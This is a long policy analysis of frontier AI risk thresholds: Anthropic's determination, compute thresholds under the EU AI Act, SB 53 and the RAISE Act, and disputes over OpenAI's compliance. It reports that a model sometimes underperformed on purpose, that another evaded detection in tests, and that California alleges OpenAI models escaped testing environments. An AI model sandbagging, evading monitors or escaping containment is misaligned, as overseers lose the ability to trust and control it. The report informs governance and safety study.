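Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17. Two days later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) summarized a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself.

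On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, which its policy did not require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The pause came 20 days after the determination, but the timing alone does not show that the threshold caused it. The pause also does not directly address the threat behind the threshold, which comes from models that Anthropic uses internally. The company's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also calls for legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

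Version 3.4 was still the current text when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, so the company had declared the threshold met without first rewording it. That counts in its favor, given how often it had changed the wording before.

### How people reacted to the redactions

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. According to AP (2026), the main finding was that development was moving "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

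Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary for it to happen, though he would have preferred fewer. He was mainly surprised that others were surprised, since the companies had been saying for some time that AI was accelerating their research. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. That would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors, provided they kept it confidential.

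Cotra considered the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. But her claim that AI caused most of the speedup depends on METR's judgment, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgment. Outside experts therefore cannot check why METR attributed 80% of the speedup to AI instead of, say, 40%. At 40%, progress without AI would have been 1.6 times as fast as before, and the case that AI had doubled progress would be much weaker.

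Anthropic could make its next determination easier to check without publishing its forecasts. It could give METR a dated record of the scores it expects from a future model and the acceleration they would imply. Once the model existed, METR could compare the forecast with the result and publish only how far off the forecast was. After a few comparisons, outsiders would know whether Anthropic tends to expect too much acceleration or too little.

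## Can a compute threshold in law serve as the criterion?

Compute thresholds in law seem to avoid two of the problems METR faced at Anthropic. A legislature, rather than the developer, sets the number, and outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training computation with one line of arithmetic from figures the developer published.

### Two numbers, ten times apart

| Law | Threshold | What happens above it | Status |
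|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A general-purpose model counts as a "frontier model", which brings duties for its developer | Signed September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as in California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
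| US executive order on AI | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers had to report the results of adversarial safety tests | Issued 2023, revoked January 2025 |

The EU revised the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the 10²⁵ compute threshold, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. *Beyond Training*, a paper from September 2026, still lists that threshold as in force.

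New York changed its definition before the law took effect. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original covered models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, as well as smaller models distilled from them, meaning they learned from the larger model or its output. Lawmakers amended the act in March 2026 to follow California. The final definition, as the law firm Davis Polk describes it, depends only on the 10²⁶ operations, so a distilled model is now covered only if it reaches that number itself.

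The EU threshold creates a presumption that the developer or the regulator can overturn. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which can be before training starts. It can argue that the model is an exception, but it must prove this and comply in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

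Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers safeguards a way to manage the risk, not evidence that the risk is absent. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### A model between the two lines

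For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word), the guidelines give this approximation:

- training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter when it processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

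- 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and 38% of California's. EU law therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California law does not count it as a frontier model. With the same number of parameters, Meta could have stayed under the EU threshold by training on 4.1 trillion tokens, and would have needed 41 trillion to cross California's.

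The formula can mislead if a reviewer enters the wrong number of parameters. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion per token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives an estimate of 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds. Counting all of them gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far above the EU threshold and close to California's.

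A reviewer can check the result against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If a developer recorded 30 million chip-hours at a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 36% utilization, the total would again be about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, compared the two methods on 23 models and found that their estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It recommends that developers report both. The Commission lets developers choose either method, provided that they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 0.8 × 10²⁵ could therefore have used slightly more than 10²⁵ without breaking the accuracy rule. This margin matters only for models near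 the threshold. Two competent reviewers would almost never disagree about whether the Llama model exceeds it, but they would disagree more often about what counts as "significantly help".

### Which computation counts

Deciding which compute to count is harder. The European Commission says that developers should in principle count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, but it lists exceptions.

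| Counts toward the EU threshold | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Evaluations and adversarial testing |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded data | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the weights that a developer merges or starts from | Training the parent model used for distillation |
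| | Training reward models, which score another model's answers |

Without the rule on synthetic data, a regulator could miss most of the computation used to develop a model. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and learning from that move took 10¹¹. A regulator that counted only the learning would have missed over 99% of the computation. Language models increasingly learn in a similar way, by attempting problems and training on the successful answers.

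California's definition covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It does not mention synthetic data, so a reviewer could calculate different compute totals for the same model under the two laws.

Other companies often modify a model after its release. In the EU, such a company generally becomes responsible for the result as a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training computation. For the Llama model, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it and stay below this limit, although a model trained from scratch with that much computation would be above the systemic-risk threshold. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original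 total, the limit drops to a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation. California's vetoed predecessor to SB 53 would have set a separate, fixed limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuned versions of covered models, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Either limit would miss most fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

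Distillation creates a different ambiguity. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and distills it into a small one with 8 × 10²⁴. The parent's training does not count toward the small model's total, so the small model falls below the EU threshold. But the Commission also treats everything a developer does after its main training run as part of the same model's life, and mentions distillation as one reason why it is hard to say where a model ends. A reviewer could therefore argue that the small model is a version of the parent, though not if a competitor had made it from the parent's answers.

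### Records that would reveal an undercount

Declared compute totals are only as reliable as the records behind them. These are the main ways a model could end up below a threshold, and the evidence a reviewer would ask to see.

| Route below the line | Useful records |
|---|---|
| The developer leaves out a training stage. | Total chip-hours, to compare with the stages that it reported |
| It starts from existing weights and counts only its own training. | The history of the starting weights |
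| It trains on a stronger model's answers. | Logs of queries to that model, and benchmark scores that are surprisingly high for the declared computation |
| It does not report the run at all. | Cloud bills, registers of large computing clusters, and reports from employees |

Chip-hours are a good check because they include all the work on a cluster, whatever the developer calls it. A reviewer can use averages instead of a log for every chip. Erben and colleagues suggest this, noting that hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. They also think it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand data from cloud companies.

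Benchmark scores are weaker evidence. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute may be the product of a hidden training run, but its developer may also have found a better algorithm. Such a score is a reason for a reviewer to ask for the other records. Registers of large clusters could become less useful if developers learn to spread a training run across many small ones, which *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses in the context of limits on training.

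### How well does computation track danger?

The case for computation as a proxy rests mainly on scaling laws, the finding that language models predict text better when trained with more computation. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 models that show this trend. They report that computation also helps predict average scores across many tasks, but not performance on any one task. A government worried about biological weapons cares about a few particular tasks, so it can learn little from even a strong general trend.

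Better algorithms weaken the link further. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below both legal thresholds. The rate is an assumption. Measuring it for the largest models would mean training many of them just for comparison, which Erben and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive.

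Data from small models show that one skill can come to require less compute before general ability does. Researchers once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on a set of school mathematics problems. Specialized training that added about 2% to the original computation raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%. The small models could not reason as flexibly across subjects, but one skill may be enough to make a model dangerous.

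This trend is different from the falling price of using AI. A company can charge less because chips have become cheaper, because it runs the model more efficiently or because it accepts a lower profit. If the price of using the Llama model fell tenfold tomorrow, its training total would still be 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fixed threshold misses more models only when developers can train equally capable ones with fewer operations. Lower prices still add to the danger, because an attacker can afford more attempts.

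Reinforcement learning improves a model's abilities without adding much to its total training computation. DeepSeek used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model on training after the main run, and Erben and colleagues judge that this improved the model's reasoning disproportionately. If Meta had given its Llama model a similar stage, the total would have risen from 3.8 × 10²⁵ to about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model would have stayed between the same two thresholds.

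Neither law counts the compute used to run a model after training, and *Beyond Training* found no existing threshold regime that imposes a duty based on it. Yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that this compute can greatly change a model's risk without any further training.

Legislators could not fix this by adding the computation used to run a model to its training total. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a million tokens of reasoning by the Llama model would take roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or one part in 47 million of its training computation. That much reasoning might solve a problem that a short answer could not, but it would barely change the total.

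The EU and California laws cover only general-purpose models, so they exclude some models whatever their size. The European Commission gives the example of a weather model that falls outside the rules despite its heavy computation because it can do little else. By the same reasoning, a specialized model for designing viruses could also fall outside the rules.

Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her conclusion is persuasive if the threshold is meant to separate dangerous models from safe ones, but less so if it only has to identify models worth examining.

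### Choosing whom to inspect

A health department with too few inspectors might start with restaurants that have more than 100 seats, because an outbreak there could make more people ill. Anyone can count seats without entering the kitchen. But the number of seats doesn't show whether a restaurant is clean, so the inspector still needs the 5 °C limit for chilled food.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly have this kind of use in mind. Heim and Koessler, in a 2024 paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that computation is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that "deserve regulatory oversight and further scrutiny", because regulators can know the amount early and outsiders can verify it. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Heim helped write both papers, so they are not independent endorsements,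 but the practical advantages are real. A developer has to plan a model's computation before training begins, when there is no model yet to test for capabilities.

For this purpose, a compute threshold meets the accountants' tests fairly well. Different reviewers would usually get the same answer, and a developer cannot reword the number after seeing its results, though it can plan a training run to stay just under the line. The threshold fails the relevance test when someone uses it to judge whether the risk from a model is acceptable. A reviewer who confirms that a model used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP knows that the EU presumption does not apply, but has learned almost nothing about whether the model is safe.

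The EU compute threshold may be out of date even as a way of choosing models. Forecasts in Erben and colleagues' study ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above it for the year to August 2026. Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

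The two obvious reasons for an update conflict. To keep covering models of the same ability as algorithms improve, the Commission would have to lower the number, which would also bring in many old and harmless models. It would have to raise the number to keep the list short. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶, which would take the Llama model off the list. Euronews (2025) reported that the technology lobby group CCIA also wants a higher number. CCIA's members would benefit from that, but the study gives a reason that does not depend on their interests, which is that a regulator with hundreds of models to examine could not examine any of them well.

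The legal standard behind the EU's compute threshold also changes over time. "High-impact capabilities" are those of the most advanced models at the time, and the European Commission does not consider this a fixed level. A developer could argue that a model from 2024 no longer has high-impact capabilities because newer models have overtaken it, and the argument might succeed even though the model is as able to help an attacker as it was before. A changing standard makes sense for a regulator deciding which models to examine first, but it would be a strange way to decide which models are safe.

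California's lawmakers acknowledged that their compute threshold has limits. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

A regulator could estimate how many capable models its threshold misses by examining a few randomly chosen models below it each year. If several were as capable as those above it, the threshold would be too high. The Commission could also use its power to designate those models individually.

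### Adding revenue, users or tests

Researchers disagree about whether compute should be used alone. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes some who favor well-designed compute thresholds, others who reject them as poor proxies, and a third group who accept them only alongside more direct measures of risk. The paper suggests that combining compute with evaluation results might work better than using either alone.

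California and New York already use a revenue test. Their full set of duties applies only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York adopted this test in place of one based on how much a developer had spent on computation. Revenue is easy to audit, and the test spares small companies, but it measures the ability to pay for compliance. A startup with revenue of $40 million that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have a frontier model but would not be subject to the duties reserved for large developers.

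The European Union noted in the AI Act's recitals that thresholds could take into account how many people a model may affect. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure this, mainly for harms such as bias that grow with widespread use. Using this measure would bring more companies under the rules and require regulators to develop new expertise, as CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* points out. It is also a poor guide to the dangers that developers' safety frameworks cover, because one user may be enough to build a weapon, and a model that speeds up research inside a company may have no outside users.

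Another proposal in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* would measure capability by combining a model's scores on several general benchmarks into one number. The regulator would compare this number with a reference model's score and update the method every six months. Such a score is closer than compute to what the law is meant to address, and the regulator would set the pass mark. But general benchmarks saturate, as the biology tests described earlier did, and a high score in mathematics does not show that a model can help with a pathogen. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues against making evaluations the main threshold because they cannot cover every risk.

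How a law combines the measures matters as much as which ones it uses. California's revenue test narrows the group of developers with full duties, because they must meet it as well as the compute threshold. The Commission's power to designate models widens the group, since it can add models below the compute threshold. Missing a dangerous model is usually worse than examining a harmless one, so when choosing models for examination, a capability test would be more useful for adding models below the threshold than for exempting models above it.

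In the EU, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can currently submit benchmark results to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. This gives the developer a reason to put little effort into bringing out the model's full ability on those tests. Before accepting the argument, the Commission would need to repeat the tests itself or have an outside evaluator do so, with the tools and compute that a determined user would have.

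## What happens when the law holds developers to their own thresholds?

California's SB 53 requires developers above its compute and revenue thresholds to write their own safety rules and follow them. This is like a city replacing its food code with a law that every restaurant must publish a food safety plan and follow it. An inspector could fine a kitchen that broke its own 5 °C limit, but not one whose plan allowed it to store food at 12 °C.

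### What California requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including safeguards, the use of outside assessors, risks from using models inside the company, and how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law does not set any threshold itself or require anyone outside the company to approve the developer's thresholds.

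The developer can also change its thresholds. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a developer loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change three weeks later. But by the time it releases the model, the developer must also publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators, and a careful reader might notice the change there.

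A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. It has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a developer that honestly misreads its own rules could apparently still be liable.

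Accountants presume that criteria set by law are suitable. SB 53 requires developers to have a framework but does not set the thresholds in it, so this presumption should not apply to the thresholds.

It is also hard to check whether a developer has followed its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits, starting only in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law only requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties. It does protect employees who work on these risks if they report a violation, and it requires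 developers who redact anything to keep the unredacted text for five years.

### A size of harm without a probability

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of these things:

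- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

These numbers set how bad an incident must be, but not how likely. Suppose a reviewer estimates that a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people. The definition would allow one lawyer to consider that risk too remote to be "material" and another to consider it material because it is 200 times the limit that Finland's nuclear regulator sets for a large radioactive release.

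Even if everyone agreed that the risk is material, that would not settle whether the developer may release the model. SB 53 requires developers to have a plan for catastrophic risks but does not forbid them to take such risks. As the law is written, a developer could state that it accepts a 1% yearly chance of such an attack, follow that rule and comply.

The number of people in the law's definition of catastrophic risk has already changed once, from 100 in the California State Assembly's analysis of the earlier bill to 50 in its analysis of a later version. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but the law does not require it to reconsider the definition of catastrophic risk.

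One exclusion in SB 53's definition is stricter than some developers' own policies. A developer may disregard the risk from information only if people can already get it in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. The developer therefore could not drop a risk from its framework just because a competitor's model gives the same dangerous answers. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, by contrast, both let competitors' releases influence their decisions.

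### New York and the European Union

New York's amended RAISE Act will rely on frameworks written by developers, much as California's law does. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared the California law with the New York bill as its sponsors had proposed it. That bill covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The phrase concerns whether a developer is responsible for a harm, not how much risk it may take.

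The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories must define measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and explain how they use the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code comes closer than California's law to what a reviewer needs, because the developer has to state an acceptance criterion and justify it. But the Code sets no maximum probability, and the developer chooses the tiers and the margin.

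A developer that departs from the Code has not necessarily broken the AI Act, since it can try to show compliance in another way. OpenAI promises to write and carry out a remediation plan if its yearly review finds that it has not adhered to the Code.

### One company, two frameworks

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to meet both California's SB 53 and the EU Code. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI designates the newer document as its official framework under SB 53, so that document is the more obvious one for the Attorney General to enforce.

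| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Levels for hacking and biology | High and Critical | Three tiers, of which the upper two closely follow High and Critical |
| Loss of control | Levels for self-improvement only | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
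| Manipulation | No levels | A risk category, but with no defined levels |
| Safeguards | Different requirements for each level | "Appropriate" measures, not listed by tier |
| At the top level | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |

The legal framework covers more kinds of risk and includes much smaller disasters, but it contains fewer specific promises. It also differs slightly from the statute, because OpenAI counts "fatalities" while SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries. An attack that killed 10 people and badly injured 60 would meet the statutory figure but not OpenAI's. The difference may have little legal effect, since OpenAI gives its figure only as an example and the statute applies anyway, but a reviewer should work from the statute.

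OpenAI decides whether to accept a risk by considering "the scale and probability of harm", its safeguards and "appropriate safety margins". It estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control, but gives no number for the highest probability it would accept. A reviewer with access to those estimates could check whether OpenAI had accepted a larger risk for one model than it had rejected for another. The company also promises to record why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. A reviewer could later use that record to check whether any of those conditions had occurred.

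OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to this framework. Material changes go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. This process meets California's rule but does not give anyone outside OpenAI a veto.

Anthropic also uses separate documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers good practice. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and all four kinds of weapon in the statute, while the voluntary policy now has no thresholds for cyberattacks or for radiological and nuclear weapons. The law therefore made Anthropic cover subjects it had left out or dropped, but it did not restore the implied promise to pause.

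Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to restore that promise and to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. SB 53 would allow a developer to make these changes but also gives it a reason not to, because the Attorney General can enforce a numerical promise much more easily than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. Whatever its reasons, xAI left the state with less to enforce when it dropped its two numerical limits.

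### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, before it had written its legal framework. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI was treating the model as High for cybersecurity. At that level, its Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against misalignment, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

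OpenAI replied that it had not needed the extra safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called its own wording "ambiguous". It said it required the safeguards only if a model's hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

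OpenAI explained this reading in the model's safety report, not in a revised framework. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the original wording ambiguous, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification. OpenAI arguably made such a change if it was adding a condition, but it had nothing to announce if it was only explaining what the rule had always meant. A company that wants to loosen a threshold therefore has a reason to call the change a clarification, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons.

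OpenAI's factual claim is also open to question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 80% of its simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for the previous coding model. OpenAI took these results to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise the model had to control a distant computer over an unreliable connection, which took a lot of guessing, waiting and trying again. It was the first model OpenAI had seen do this reliably. But when Irregular gave it a separate set of multi-stage attacks to plan and carry out, it completed none. The model's improved autonomy may still have been well short of the level OpenAI had in mind.

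The weakest part of OpenAI's case is that it treated two uncertain abilities differently. It rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule out that level. For long-range autonomy, it accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked the ability, while conceding that it had no definitive way to measure it. If OpenAI had applied the same test to autonomy as to hacking, it might have needed the safeguards even under its own reading.

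Tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, showed why those safeguards mattered. When told to sabotage other AI systems in a test environment, the model did so better than expert engineers and all earlier models Apollo had tested. Apollo also found that the model rarely deceived people without such instructions, though it sometimes underperformed on purpose.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public was left with two readings of the rule and no official decision between them. A decision either way would have been valuable because companies would have learned whether they may settle an ambiguity in their own favor after a model is ready. An investigator would also have needed OpenAI's internal records to reach one, since the Preparedness Framework ties the misalignment safeguards to large-scale use inside the company.

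### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, this time about the new legal framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and described the Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how those practices fit specific regulations.

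For hacking, the omission makes little practical difference. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and the third tier has nearly the same definition, so readers can work out the tier themselves. They can't do this for loss of control because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. A model reaches the second tier if it roughly matches an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. Astra sometimes evaded detection in OpenAI's tests. Publishing a tier would have disclosed judgments such as whether this counts as reliable evasion.

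It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. In its framework, OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", not to assign every model a tier in every category. It could hardly have assigned one for manipulation, since it had defined no levels for that category. But SB 53 requires a developer to publish summaries of the risk assessments it carries out under its framework, along with the results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have summarized the result, with or without a tier. If it didn't, it would have to explain why an assessment was not appropriate or practicable for a model it knew was hard to monitor.

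The maximum fine also depends on how a court counts violations. It is $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one violation, and $12 million if each of the four missing categories counts separately for each release.

### California sues on other grounds

California took OpenAI to court in November 2026, but the case concerns the Hugging Face breach. The Attorney General had opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September. The office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

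The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that its models had escaped from their testing environment. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI can still contest these allegations.

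SB 53 covers such a breach poorly. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A hack that hurts nobody would have to qualify on other grounds, for example that the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, which originally opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

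In a nuisance claim, the court applies a standard that OpenAI did not write. The judge can ask whether the company's testing unreasonably endangered the public, even if OpenAI followed every rule in its framework. But such cases usually come after something has gone wrong, and a ruling on one testing environment would not establish how much risk other developers may take.

The state has also had trouble getting evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that it had asked OpenAI for comment. If the state's account is right, even an official with subpoena power may learn less about a developer than METR learned about Anthropic with the company's agreement.

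### Moving the decision to government

Some developers now support laws that would take part of this decision away from them. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026 would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and would let the government block risky training. Officials could treat a developer's threshold as evidence, but unless the law specified how much risk justified stopping a training run, they would have to decide that themselves. Reviewers lack the same number now, although a developer could not change the limit that officials chose.

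## Can a numerical limit on risk serve as the criterion?

Suppose a regulator ruled that a new model may add no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. A reviewer would no longer have to decide what "significantly help" means or treat training compute as a sign of danger. The limit would apply to the harm itself, as the limits for airliners and reactors do. But the reviewer would need an estimate of that chance, and two competent people's estimates could differ by a factor of thousands.

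### Starting from the acceptable risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out an influential proposal for using such limits. (The account of the AI Action Summit meeting has the same title.) A regulator, or the developer if no regulator acts, would first decide how much risk is too much. The developer would then work out which abilities would push the risk above that limit and set its capability thresholds accordingly. It would rely mainly on these thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, because it can test for an ability more reliably than it can estimate a risk.

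To get from the limit to an ability, the developer needs a risk model, which is a threat model with an estimated probability for each step. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a weapon that would kill a thousand people, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without the new AI model. If *p* is the chance with it, the limit above requires:

- 20 × (*p* − 10⁻⁶) ≤ 10⁻⁴
- *p* ≤ 6 × 10⁻⁶

The threshold would then be any ability that makes an attempt more than six times as likely to succeed. This would quantify "significantly help". In the laboratory trial with novices, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates had an upper bound of 2.62, so the tested models would have fallen below this threshold, provided that the trial's harmless tasks were a fair substitute for a real attack. If the regulator made the limit ten times stricter, the threshold would drop to a 1.5-fold increase,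 and the same trial could not show whether the models fell below it.

Koessler and colleagues see other advantages in a numerical limit. A limit on deaths or damage can use the same unit for hacking and biological weapons, so a developer would be less likely to guard heavily against one and neglect the other. If the developer has to accept the limit in advance, it can't wait for a risk estimate before deciding how much risk is acceptable. The limit also leaves the developer free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

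They do not think anyone should apply the limit directly and mechanically yet, mainly because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare by nature, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might want to attack and where society is vulnerable. A strict limit would also reward a developer for producing a low estimate.

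For now, they would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them. An estimate above the limit could require the developer to tell its board, run more tests or ask a regulator for permission. But even if the estimate suggests that a capability threshold allows too much risk, the developer could leave the threshold unchanged because it considers the model's benefits substantial or has good reasons to distrust the estimate. This is sensible advice for a company managing its own risks, but it is less useful to a reviewer because the developer would still decide whether the risk is acceptable.

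### The forms a limit can take

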